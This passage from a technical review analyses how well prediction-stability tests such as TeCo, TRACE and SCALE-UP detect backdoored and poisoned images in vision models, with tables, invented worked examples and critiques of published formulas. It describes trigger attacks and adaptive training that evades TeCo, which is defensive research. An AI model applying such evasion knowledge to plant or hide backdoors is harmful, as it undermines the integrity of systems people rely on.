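| Clean accuracy lost, in percentage points | 3.7–7.1 | 0.7–3.7 | 9.3–15.5 |

BDMAE removes patches but leaves overlays and warps almost untouched, as one would expect from an operation that hides and replaces parts of a picture. ZIP is much better against overlays and warps but reduces clean accuracy more. BATT, whose trigger is a rotation of the whole picture, survives all three because none of them rotates the picture back. A random rotation would presumably disturb this trigger.

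Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. ShrinkPad disabled WaNet's trigger in about two thirds of the pictures here, so a test based on changed predictions should do much better than the 0.531 in the SCALE-UP comparison. The two groups may have shrunk the pictures by different amounts. With BadNets, ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points in *REFINE*, against about 3 in the four-pixel version that Li and colleagues tested, which suggests that *REFINE* used a harsher setting. A harsher setting would also explain why PhysicalBA succeeded only 13.7% of the time in *REFINE*, though it had completely withstood four-pixel shrinking.

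A trigger's survival rate on one dataset does not carry over to another. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, PhysicalBA had a success rate of 56.7% after ShrinkPad, and Blend had 24.5%.

### Unevenness as a warning sign

If the defender can't predict whether q will be high or low, one way out is to try many transformations and look for disagreement among them. TeCo, the test for new inputs in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, does this with 15 standard kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity:

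1. Record the label that the model predicts for the picture.
2. Take one kind of damage and raise its severity from 1 to 5 until the predicted label changes.
3. Write down the level at which it changed, or 6 if it never did.
4. Repeat this for the other 14 kinds.
5. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers and flag the picture if it is above a threshold.

In an invented example with five kinds of damage, the frog with the grid keeps its label at every level of noise, fog and brightening, but loses it at level 2 of blur and level 1 of pixelation. Recording the level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does, gives 6, 6, 6, 2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The unmarked frog becomes gradually harder to recognise under all five, giving 3, 4, 4, 3 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.7. At a threshold of 1, TeCo flags only the frog with the grid.

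The test uses only predicted labels and needs no clean pictures. It doesn't depend on which kinds of damage disable the trigger, as long as some do and others don't. It would therefore miss a trigger that survived all 15 kinds at every level, because that trigger would score 0, the least suspicious value.

The TeCo paper covers seven attacks on five datasets and four types of network, with 10% of each training set poisoned. The average AUROC was 0.943. On WaNet, TeCo scored between 0.888 and 0.987, whereas STRIP never scored above 0.726. TeCo's worst result was 0.682, on BadNets with CIFAR-10 and MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer. A residual network gave 0.911 on the same images and attack. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the trigger and the damage were the same, so the network must have made the difference.

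A good threshold can be hard to choose even when the AUROC is high. With the threshold fixed at 1 for every case, TeCo classified about 79% of the pictures correctly on average, but only 65% on Tiny ImageNet with a residual network, where its average AUROC was 0.969. The test is also slow, since one picture can require 75 predictions in addition to the one for the original, which could mean 3.75 million for a training set of 50,000 pictures. Lowering the maximum severity reduces this number, and the paper reports only a small loss of accuracy on most datasets.

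An attacker who controls training can try to evade TeCo by adding a loss term that makes a picture with the trigger respond to each kind of damage as its clean version does. When the paper tested this on BadNets, the AUROC fell to between 0.576 and 0.675, but the attack success rate also dropped from 95% to between 30% and 74%. The paper takes this as evidence that evading TeCo sacrifices too much of the attack's success. Its results for ISSBA on CIFAR-10 are evidence against that, since the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 while the attack still succeeded 92% of the time and clean accuracy fell by only 3 points. The same method failed on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed above 0.91.

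### Using both directions at once

TeCo combines stability under one kind of damage and fragility under another into a single sign of poison. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately, with one transformation for each. Their method, TRACE, is for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and give each box a class and a confidence score. A trigger can make a detector report a person who isn't there or miss people who are.

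To detect triggers that create false objects, TRACE changes the background. It blends the picture with a series of other scenes at low opacity, 15% in one example, and records how the confidence for each object varies. Detectors rely heavily on context, so a car over a volcanic crater gets a different confidence than a car on a road. A trigger works without context, so the confidence for a false object varies little. In a trial with 50 backgrounds, the confidence for a false "person" had a variance of 0.008. TRACE therefore treats low variance as suspicious, as STRIP does.

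Some clean objects are as steady as ones with triggers. Stop signs, for example, all look alike, and detectors recognise them in any setting. TRACE therefore compares each steady object with a reference image of its predicted class and excludes it if the two look similar. The image's background score is the lowest variance among the remaining objects.

A trigger that hides objects from the detector leaves no box to measure, so TRACE pastes a stop sign into the picture at many random positions. In a clean picture, the detector finds the sign with high confidence nearly everywhere. If the picture contains such a trigger, confidence drops sharply when the sign is near the trigger and recovers when the sign covers it completely. Covering the trigger can also let the detector find the hidden objects again. High variance in confidence across positions is therefore suspicious, as high variance is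 in the feature-consistency test.

The final score is

Trace(x) = s(V_F) − s(V_B), with s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

where V_F is the variance when the pasted sign moves and V_B the variance when the background changes. TRACE flags the picture if the score is above a threshold. As printed, the formula may give the two parts unequal weight. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so s(V_B) always lies between 0.5 and about 0.56. V_F also counts newly appearing objects and has no such limit.

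Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on seven attacks, using three datasets and three types of detector. Its AUROC, averaged over the attacks, was between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on the dataset and detector. Their adaptations of the classifier tests did little better than guessing, averaging 0.55 to 0.60 for TeCo, 0.53 to 0.57 for STRIP and 0.46 to 0.48 for SCALE-UP. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to transformations that treat every pixel alike, although objects and background affect a detector's output differently. Removing either half of TRACE made it worse on two attacks that combine vanishing and appearing objects.

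The method was weaker on an attack with no added pattern, in which two ordinary things appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella, trigger the backdoor. Its AUROC on this attack was between 0.75 and 0.85. All of these tests used new inputs, not training images.

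## The model whose predictions are tested

Li and colleagues ran the same label-consistent attack on two networks and then shrank the test pictures by two pixels. The attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 24.2% in ResNet-34, but only from 95.6% to 67.1% in VGG-19. The trigger and the transformation were the same, so the survival rate q must depend on the network too. A test can therefore flag an image with one preliminary model and pass it with another.

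The defender chooses the preliminary model's architecture, how long to train it, and whether to alter the images during training, and each of these choices can change the ranking.

### Cropping and flipping during training

Image classifiers usually train on randomly altered copies of the training images, a practice called data augmentation. In each pass through the data, the network receives every image cropped or flipped in a new way.

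This can weaken a backdoor. A random four-pixel crop removes a 3×3 corner patch about 40% of the time, so the network would often train on the frog labelled "aeroplane" without the patch. But the crop can also leave the patch whole in a new place, and the network may learn to recognise it wherever it appears. If it does, q under the same crop rises from 1.2% to 30.9%. Both effects make a test that looks for unstable predictions less effective, because the network learns the trigger less well and the trigger is harder to disturb.

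Chen and colleagues therefore switched augmentation off while their network learned the backdoor. Guo and colleagues, who developed SCALE-UP, also trained without it for every attack except PhysicalBA, to show each attack's properties more clearly. PhysicalBA was also the only patch attack that ShrinkPad detected poorly. ShrinkPad's good scores on the other patch attacks may therefore not carry over to networks trained with the usual augmentation.

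Li and colleagues strengthened attacks by flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training, and a network trained this way can respond more strongly to an altered trigger than to the original. With the strengthened label-consistent attack, VGG-19 assigned 86.0% of unaltered test pictures with the trigger to the target class, and 97.2% after the pictures were shrunk by two pixels. The rate probably rose because most of the training pictures with the trigger had been shrunk.

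Stronger augmentation can stop much of the poison from working. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) added a 4×4 patch to CIFAR-10 pictures of one class without changing the labels. They compared ordinary training with training that combined pictures using mixup or CutMix. Mixup averages two pictures and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas.

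| Training | Attack success, whole class poisoned | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 10% of class poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix works because it can cut the patch apart, whereas mixup leaves it in the picture. The accuracy of 85% is about what a 94% accurate network would score if it misclassified every clean picture of the poisoned class. Every training picture of an aeroplane had a patch, so the network apparently learned to recognise the patch instead of the aeroplane.

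The order was different for Witches' Brew, an attack that makes faint changes to training images so that a network misclassifies one chosen picture. It succeeded 90% of the time against a network trained with ordinary flips and crops, 75% with CutMix and 45% with mixup. This attack has no trigger, so the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors, but it shows that poison can still work despite ordinary augmentation. Borgnia and colleagues did not measure the stability of predictions in either experiment.

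More recently, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, found that augmentation made poisoning more harmful. They deleted half the points from up to 40% of the training objects in one of two classes. They then trained one classifier on the resulting data and another on synthetic objects from a generator trained on the same data. At 40% poisoning, the attack success rate was 5.8% for the first classifier and 17.6% for the second. The rate here is the increase in missed objects as a share of all test objects.

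A generator can reproduce the damage in new objects, which a random crop cannot do. The attack also had no trigger. The result is therefore a reason for caution about synthetic training data, but it is little evidence on whether crops make triggers more robust. Li and colleagues' experiment tests that question much more directly.

A defender can train the preliminary model, where the backdoor should be easy to find, without augmentation and train the final model with strong augmentation.

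### How long to train

Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs before fine-tuning, while Guo and colleagues trained for 200. Two epochs were enough for the triggers Chen and colleagues used, but a network may need longer to learn a weaker trigger or one that appears in fewer images.

With long training, the network can also memorise individual clean images. Its predictions for those images then become steadier, so a test that flags steady predictions is worse at telling them from poisoned images. In the small model with one transformed copy, such a test has an AUROC of 0.875 when the trigger survival rate is 0.95 and clean predictions change 80% of the time. If memorising lowers the 80% to 50%, the AUROC drops to 0.725.

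Memorising clean training images would make their predictions steadier, which helps a test that flags changing predictions, but the network can memorise poisoned images too. If it has trained many times on a particular frog labelled "aeroplane", it may still predict "aeroplane" when a rotation spoils the grid. Suppose the trigger survives a transformation with probability q = 0.1 and clean predictions change 5% of the time. The AUROC is then 0.925, but it falls to 0.79 if the network remembers the false label in 30% of the cases where the trigger fails. An attack success rate measured on new pictures doesn't include this effect, so it can underestimate how stable predictions are on the poisoned training images.

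There is little direct evidence that long training does harm. Guo and colleagues suspect that memorised clean images cause SCALE-UP's failures on MNIST and GTSRB, but they did not vary the length of training to check. The right length probably depends on the dataset.

### Images the model has already seen

Privacy research has measured how a network's predictions on its training images differ from those on other images. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) did this with a measurement much like a stability test. They rotated or shifted each picture slightly, recorded whether the predicted labels were still correct, and guessed that pictures with robust predictions came from the training set. They expect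 this to work because training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training images, so a small change is less likely to move a training image across it.

The simplest attack of this kind guesses that every misclassified picture is new. If half the pictures come from the training set, its accuracy is

½ + (accuracy on training images − accuracy on new images)/2.

On CIFAR-100, with 30,000 training images, this baseline was right 83.5% of the time. Rotations and shifts raised that to only 84.6%, while a method that searched for the smallest change able to alter the prediction reached 88.0%. So predictions on training images were more stable, but testing them with rotations and shifts revealed little beyond what was already clear from whether the model classified the original image correctly.

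The size of the transformation also matters. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 training images, the attack beat the baseline with rotations of 1 to 8 degrees and shifts of one or two pixels. Smaller changes rarely altered any prediction, and larger ones often made the predictions wrong for training images and new images alike. Chen and colleagues rotate by up to 180 degrees, so most of their rotations are far outside that range, and whether the model was trained on the images may make little difference to their test. Noise is more of a concern, because Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that, with fewer than 300 queries per image, stability under random noise revealed membership better than their other label-only methods.

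These networks overfitted heavily. The one trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images classified only about half of new images correctly, and the attacks became weaker as the training set grew. The simple baseline would be only 54% accurate on a network that classifies all its training images and 92% of new images correctly.

Even a modest difference in scores can sharply raise the false-alarm rate, however, because the threshold lies in the tail of the scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and a defender reuses a threshold from a system that screens new inputs, where it flags the steadiest 5% of clean images. If the clean training images score half a standard deviation lower than new ones, the same threshold flags 12.6% of them. Among 49,500 clean images, that is about 6,200 false alarms instead of 2,475. A difference of one standard deviation raises the rate to 26%, so it would take a difference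 of roughly that size to explain the worst of RPP's excess false alarms by itself.

If a test instead flags images whose predictions change, clean training images rarely reach a threshold set on new pictures. The test then raises fewer false alarms than planned, but it can also miss poisoned images that stay below the threshold.

A defender could add the calibration images to the preliminary model's training set, so that the model trains on them as often as on the images under inspection. The ranking argument behind the conformal threshold should then still hold, since it requires only that nothing distinguishes calibration images from clean inspected ones. The defender could also split the data in half, train a model on each half, and use each model to test the other half. This would halve the number of poisoned images each model trains on, which could be a problem when there are only 150.

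Augmentation complicates this too. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on every shift of each picture up to a given distance. With shifts of up to five pixels, accuracy on new pictures rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, so the networks overfitted less. Yet the attack that used shifts became more successful, because the networks had trained on the shifted copies.

Other studies found that augmentation makes membership harder to detect. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports that an attack on CIFAR-100 was 97.5% accurate against a network trained without augmentation, 89.3% with simple augmentation and 71.0% with random augmentation. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) also reports that augmentation weakens attacks, and attributes this to reduced overfitting.

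Part of the disagreement comes from what the attacks measure. The 2024 paper's attacks query the model only with the original picture, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attack based on confidence also became weaker with augmentation. But *Membership-Doctor* used altered copies as well when attacking networks trained with augmentation, so this can't be the whole explanation. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained the networks in the shift experiment on every possible shift in every pass to make the effect as large as possible. It may be much smaller with ordinary random augmentation. A defender can reduce the risk by testing with a transformation that the preliminary model was not trained on.

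### Different architectures

Chen and colleagues tried their feature-consistency score on four networks, using CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger.

| Network | Number of features | Poisoned share of the top 5% | Clean share of the bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 512 | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 9.00% | 100% |
| DenseNet-161 | 8,832 | 21.09% | 99.93% |

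Poisoned images made up 9% of the training set (4,500 of 50,000), so with ResNet-50 the top group contained no more poison than a random sample would. The ranking was better than random at the bottom, though, where the group was 100% clean instead of the 91% expected by chance. Nearly all the poisoned images were in the undecided middle.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap between poisoned and clean scores shrinks as the number of features grows, and that Euclidean distance may not suit long feature lists. That could happen if only a few features respond to the trigger and a rotation changes all the others, because those other changes would then make up most of the distance. But DenseNet-161 has more than four times as many features as ResNet-50 and did better, so the number of features can't be the only cause. The networks also differ in depth and design. ResNet-50 may have needed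 more than two epochs to learn the trigger. The published attack success rate of 100% doesn't rule that out, because the clean accuracy of about 91% reported with it suggests that both figures came from a network trained for much longer.

To test the explanation, one could give ResNet-50 a final layer of 512 features and ResNet-18 one of 2,048, and see whether precision depends on the number of features or on the rest of the network. Measuring the attack success rate just before scoring would show whether the larger networks had learned the backdoor by then. Comparing the same features by direction instead of distance would show whether the Euclidean distance is the problem.

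SCALE-UP uses only predicted labels, so the number of features can't affect its score directly, but its results also varied with the network. Guo and colleagues obtained these AUROC values on Tiny ImageNet without using any clean pictures:

| Attack | Residual network | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Label-consistent | 0.904 | 0.846 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.939 | 0.907 |
| TUAP | 0.763 | 0.858 |
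| WaNet | 0.943 | 0.893 |
| ISSBA | 0.948 | 0.767 |

ISSBA was much harder to detect with VGG-19, and TUAP was easier, so neither network is better for every attack. Under BadNets, RPP's detection rate was lowest on ImageNet10, where Lin and colleagues used a vision transformer. The images also differed, so the architecture may not be the reason.

### Backdoors learned from very little poison

An attacker can also affect the preliminary model by supplying less poison. When Guo and colleagues reduced the poison in a BadNets attack to 200 images, or 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack success rate fell below 70%. SCALE-UP had an AUROC above 0.95 for new pictures whose trigger fooled the model. For all new pictures with the trigger, including those the model classified correctly, the AUROC was lower, but above 0.8.

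A simple average accounts for the difference. If the trigger fools the model in 70% of pictures, and SCALE-UP scores 0.95 on those and 0.5 on the rest, the overall AUROC is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

When the trigger has no effect, the model treats the picture much like a clean one, and brightening reveals nothing unusual.

The relevant figure for someone screening inputs is 0.95, since they may care only about the pictures that fool the model. But cleaning a training set requires finding all 200 poisoned images, because the final model might learn more from them. The experiment doesn't show how many of those SCALE-UP would catch, because it tested new pictures. The network may have memorised the false labels of the poisoned images it trained on, even where the trigger alone would not have fooled it.

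The poisoning rate alone doesn't determine whether a network learns a backdoor. On an imbalanced version of MNIST, Lin and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 95% with only 0.3% of the training set poisoned. With a trigger smaller than 0.8 and a similarly low poisoning rate, the success rate dropped to around 20%.

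## Poisoned and clean images that break the rule

The small model of trigger survival covers only poisoned images with false labels, whose predictions change when the trigger fails. Many other poisoned images behave differently, and many clean images have unusually fragile or steady predictions for reasons unrelated to poison.

### Clean-label poison

Suppose the poisoned image really shows an aeroplane. If a rotation spoils the trigger, what remains is a picture of an aeroplane, and the network should still predict "aeroplane". The prediction changes only if the trigger fails and the rotation also makes the aeroplane unrecognisable. With the trigger survival rate q and the probability d that the transformation changes a clean prediction, this happens with probability

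(1 − q) · d,

which can't exceed d. Poisoned images are then never less stable than clean ones, however fragile the trigger is. For a single transformed copy, a test that flags changed labels has an AUROC of ½ − qd/2, and a test that flags unchanged labels has ½ + qd/2. The next table applies this to the two transformations used earlier as examples.

| Transformation and rule | AUROC, false labels | AUROC, true labels |
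|---|---|---|
| Gentle, disables the trigger (q = 0.1, d = 0.05); flag changed labels | 0.925 | 0.498 |
| Harsh, spares the trigger (q = 0.95, d = 0.8); flag unchanged labels | 0.875 | 0.880 |

A test that looks for changing predictions therefore fails when the poisoned images have true labels, while one that looks for steady predictions is almost unaffected. The fine-tuning step that Chen and colleagues added for clean-label attacks avoids this problem only because their test compares features, which can change a lot while the predicted label stays the same.

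The calculation assumes that a poisoned aeroplane without its trigger is as easy to recognise as any other aeroplane. This is doubtful for the label-consistent attack, because Turner and colleagues deliberately made the aeroplanes hard to classify. If the network misclassifies 40% of the distorted aeroplanes once the trigger fails, their predictions change in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases under the gentle transformation, compared with 5% for clean images. The AUROC of the test for changed labels then rises from 0.498 to 0.655. The distortion that makes the attack work could therefore also make it easier to detect, unless the network has memorised the labels of these images. This effect is weaker for SIG, which adds only stripes.

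Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, compared the feature-consistency method with their own method, which relies on steady predictions. They first used the feature-consistency method to pick out sensitive images and made the network unlearn them. Each entry below gives the remaining attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Imagenette is a small, ten-class subset of ImageNet.

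| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (false labels) | 57.6% / 69.8% | 1.2% / 67.5% | 0.1% / 29.4% |
| Blend (false labels) | 70.6% / 45.2% | 98.5% / 37.0% | 89.9% / 8.2% |
| SIG (true labels) | 0.3% / 61.5% | 93.5% / 38.6% | 80.1% / 7.4% |

The CIFAR results for BadNets and SIG match the clean-label argument, but the order is reversed on Imagenette. Blend also survived on all three datasets despite its false labels, although Chen and colleagues had reduced its success rate to below 0.5% on CIFAR-10. The procedure evidently damaged the networks too. With SIG on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 84.7% to 38.6%. The table is therefore weak evidence about the ranking.

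Pu and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 5% for every attack, defined as a share of the whole dataset. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up only 1% of the data, so an attacker can't reach 5% by altering existing images of one class. Either the rate means something else for SIG or some of the labels were false.

Pu and colleagues' own method, MeCa, changes a random patch of each image in the direction that most increases the network's error. It treats the images whose predictions change most as clean, makes the network unlearn them, and repeats this with a larger share of the data. The network gradually loses its ability to recognise ordinary objects but keeps its response to the trigger. MeCa then trains a new network on the images that the old one misclassifies. With SIG, the attack success rate fell to 0% on Imagenette, 2.6% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on CIFAR-100. This fits the expectation that true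 labels don't hinder a test for steady predictions. However, the repeated unlearning may have contributed more than the stability score, because their plots show that some poisoned and clean images had similar scores at the start.

### Faint triggers, per-image triggers and rotations

A four-pixel crop keeps at least 28 × 28 of the 32 × 32 pixels, so a pattern that covers the whole image loses less than a quarter of its area, but the same crop often removes a small corner patch entirely. If the network still recognises the shifted full-image pattern, the prediction stays the same and a test for changing predictions misses the image.

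Noise is more likely to disrupt such patterns. Pu and colleagues state a theorem that a poisoned image keeps the target class after a perturbation if the training set contains as many poisoned images as clean ones. The theorem can't hold in general, because they put no limit on the perturbation, which could exactly cancel the trigger.

In the noise trial by Guo and colleagues, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 0.531 for WaNet and 0.467 for ISSBA, close to guessing, as on CIFAR-10. When the transformation is noise, neither rule can tell these attacks' poisoned images from clean ones, which counts against both views.

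Faintness alone doesn't explain the result. A pattern that changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.02 has a size ‖δ‖ of about 1.11, slightly more than the 1.04 of the 3×3 patch in the earlier example. An ideal detector that knew both patterns would recognise them about equally well in noise, because it could add up the weak evidence from the whole picture. Neural networks may be worse at adding up such evidence than at recognising a few strongly altered adjacent pixels.

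The networks in the noise trial may also have been unusual. Guo and colleagues report that WaNet and ISSBA make CIFAR-10 networks sensitive to noisy inputs in general. They trained the networks for this trial to respond to noise much as clean networks do, so that the backdoor would be harder to notice. A defender's preliminary model would not have been trained this way, so noise might change its predictions on clean images more often. That would make poisoned images with steady predictions easier to find.

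ISSBA uses a different pattern for each image, which is mainly a problem for methods that look for one shared trigger, such as MSPC with its single mask. A stability test scores each image separately, so it can work even when the patterns differ, as SCALE-UP's good result on ISSBA shows.

Triggers that work only on pictures of certain classes are evidence against the rule that predictions change less for poisoned images, but only under some transformations. Such triggers are a known weakness of STRIP. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.617 for STRIP against such an attack, compared with 0.949 for ShrinkPad and 0.971 for SCALE-UP.

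Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used rotation as the trigger in *Just Rotate it*. They found that STRIP removed less than 11% of the poisoned images while discarding 10% of the clean ones, about the same as removing images at random.

### Poison without a trigger

Witches' Brew uses no trigger and is meant to make a network misclassify one chosen, unaltered picture. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes another attack of this kind. The poisoned training images keep their true labels, but the attacker changes them slightly so that their features resemble those of the chosen picture. A network that learns to classify these images correctly then tends to put the chosen picture in the same class.

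There is no trigger here for a transformation to disturb. The network hasn't learned a rule that a certain pattern means "bird", so the survival rate q doesn't apply. If a poisoned training image shows a bird and has the label "bird", the network can predict "bird" from the animal itself, before and after a rotation. Predictions for poisoned and clean images should change about equally often, giving an AUROC of about 0.5 whichever end of the ranking the defender flags. Much the same applies to Sleeper Agent's training images, which contain no patch.

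A weaker signal could still exist, because an image whose features resemble those of another class may lie close to the boundary between the two, where a small change can alter the prediction. But training may have pushed the boundary away from that image, making its prediction steadier. Direct measurements that could settle this are hard to find.

Defences against this kind of poison tend to use evidence other than the stability of predictions. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each training image with the k images whose features are most similar. A poisoned bird image whose features resemble those of a dog has mostly dog images as neighbours, so its label doesn't match theirs and the defender removes it. The choice of k determines how much poison the defender misses and how many clean images they remove. The test doesn't need transformed copies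 of the images.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that targeted poisoning attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. They suggest that defenders should instead identify and protect the test pictures that are easiest to attack. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, they ran 900 attacks, pairing each of 100 test pictures of aeroplanes with each of the nine wrong classes, and gave each attack eight trials. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17.4% worked in fewer than 40% of their trials.

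How hard a picture was to classify accounted for much of the difference. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and recorded how often they classified each test picture correctly during training. Attacks on the pictures with the least consistent results succeeded 93.8% of the time on average. For the pictures the networks classified most reliably, the average was as low as 47.3% for some of the wrong classes. Unstable predictions can therefore help a defender find pictures that are vulnerable to attack, though Xu and colleagues measured stability during training and not under transformations. Their result doesn't show that the poisoned training images themselves have unstable predictions.

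### Clean images with fragile predictions

A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. A network is right to change its prediction to "9", but a test for changing predictions will treat the image much like a poisoned image whose trigger has stopped working. Chen and colleagues' rotations of up to 180 degrees are therefore a poor choice for digits. Wu and colleagues point out that strong rotations can also change the meaning of traffic signs, such as those for left and right turns.

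Other objects keep their meaning when turned but become hard to recognise. Wu and colleagues pasted bottles into photographs and tested an object detector trained on clean data. The detector missed 14.3% of upright bottles, 36.4% of those turned 15 degrees, 49.1% at 30 degrees and 79.7% at 90 degrees. If a classifier missed bottles at the same rates, a 30-degree rotation would change at least 35% of its predictions for them. Poisoned images would then be less stable than clean bottles only if q was below 0.65.

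Cropping can remove a small object near the edge of a picture, just as it can remove a trigger. If a bird in the corner occupied only 3×3 pixels, a random four-pixel crop would remove it as often as it would remove a trigger of that size.

Even a small share of fragile clean images can greatly reduce the test's precision. Suppose a rotation changes the prediction for 90% of the 500 poisoned images in the earlier training set. If it also changes the prediction for 3% of the clean images, the test's precision is only 25%, even if it makes no errors on the other clean images.

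Whether a mislabelled clean image looks poisoned can depend on how long the network has trained. Suppose someone has labelled an ordinary frog "aeroplane" by mistake. Early in training, the network probably predicts "frog", and a mild rotation doesn't change that prediction. Later, it may memorise the false label. If a rotation then makes the image different enough from the memorised one, the prediction changes from "aeroplane" back to "frog", as it does for a poisoned frog whose trigger fails. A test for changing predictions could flag both. Removing the mislabelled frog may do no harm, but flagging it counts as a false alarm when researchers measure how well the test finds poison. *VDC* (2023), a paper on cleaning datasets, reports that existing detectors of poison and of wrong labels each work well only on their own kind of bad data.

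Rare types, such as a seaplane among airliners, are likely to be fragile because the network has seen few similar pictures and may be unsure about them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) examines how uncertainty relates to changed predictions. Kalita and Singh applied six mild transformations to each picture: rotation, brightening, noise, a change in contrast, blur and JPEG compression. They then combined the share of unchanged labels with the change in confidence into a consistency score.

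Their main theorem concerns a network's logits, the numbers it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Let γ be the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, and Δ the list of changes that a transformation makes to them. The predicted label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The gap γ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities. If a network gives 0.55 to "frog" and 0.45 to "bird", γ is about 0.20, and a change of size 0.14 can be enough to alter the label. If it gives 0.98 to "aeroplane" and 0.02 to "frog", γ is about 3.89, and the change must be at least 2.75 to alter the label.

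In every family of models, the consistency score was worse on average than the network's own confidence at identifying misclassified clean pictures, across 201 evaluations in total. For one group of convolutional networks, the score's AUROC was 0.057 lower, although it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among pictures with similar gaps, the size of Δ predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. On clean data, then, a changed label is mostly a sign that the network was already unsure.

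A defender could identify some false alarms by checking the network's confidence in its original prediction. A changed prediction is weak evidence of poison if that confidence was low, and stronger evidence if it was high and the transformation was mild. This check wouldn't help with an upside-down 6 or a memorised wrong label, because the network can be confident about both before the transformation.

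Kalita and Singh also tested pictures with small disturbances designed to mislead the network. The consistency score separated them from clean pictures with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A backdoor also makes a network confident for the wrong reason, so the result gives some support to testing for changes that confidence doesn't predict, even though these disturbances aren't backdoor triggers.

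### Clean images with steady predictions

A test that flags steady predictions can wrongly flag clean images that its transformation barely changes. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background. When SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, black stays at 0 and white stays at 1, so only the grey edges of the strokes become brighter. Lin and colleagues found that SCALE-UP flagged 98.9% of poisoned MNIST images but also 17.5% of clean ones when the largest class was only twice the size of the smallest. Stronger imbalance could raise the false-positive rate much further.

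The effect of brightening on white strokes is a simpler explanation for SCALE-UP's trouble with MNIST than the overfitting that Guo and colleagues suspect. A defender could test this explanation by trying a different transformation on the same network. It doesn't explain SCALE-UP's failures on GTSRB, whose colour photographs don't have MNIST's black background.

Steady predictions can also be wrong. Kalita and Singh found that models for OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, made many errors that persisted under mild transformations. The pattern remained when they retrained the whole network. The official training and test sets contain the classes in different proportions, which was part of the cause. Correcting for this removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average consistency. A test for steady predictions could flag many such clean scans, and checking whether the predictions were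 correct wouldn't reliably clear them.

Clean images of some classes are also steadier under brightening than others. To correct for this, the defender measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of SCALE-UP's score, SPC, for clean images of each class. The usual adjustment would be

(SPC(x) − μ) / σ,

using the values for the class that the model predicts for x. Guo and colleagues print SPC(x) − μ/σ instead, and add that the method automatically balances the two terms. Without that balancing, the printed formula could give strange results. In a class with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, an image with a score of 1 would get 2 from the usual formula, which is suspicious, but −17 from the printed one.

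Even the usual adjustment can go wrong, because the model puts poisoned images in the target class. Here is an example with invented scores, in which clean aeroplanes are steadier than clean frogs:

| Image | Predicted class | SPC | Class mean | Class standard deviation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean aeroplane | Aeroplane | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clean frog | Frog | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
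| Frog with the grid | Aeroplane | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Before the adjustment, the frog with the grid has the highest score. Afterwards it ties with the clean frog, because the model predicts "aeroplane" for the poisoned frog and clean aeroplanes are steady. If "frog" were the target class, the adjustment would help, because a poisoned aeroplane with a score of 1 would get 3.5, far above both clean images. The adjustment never changes the order of images with the same predicted class, so it can't separate the poisoned frog from steady clean aeroplanes.

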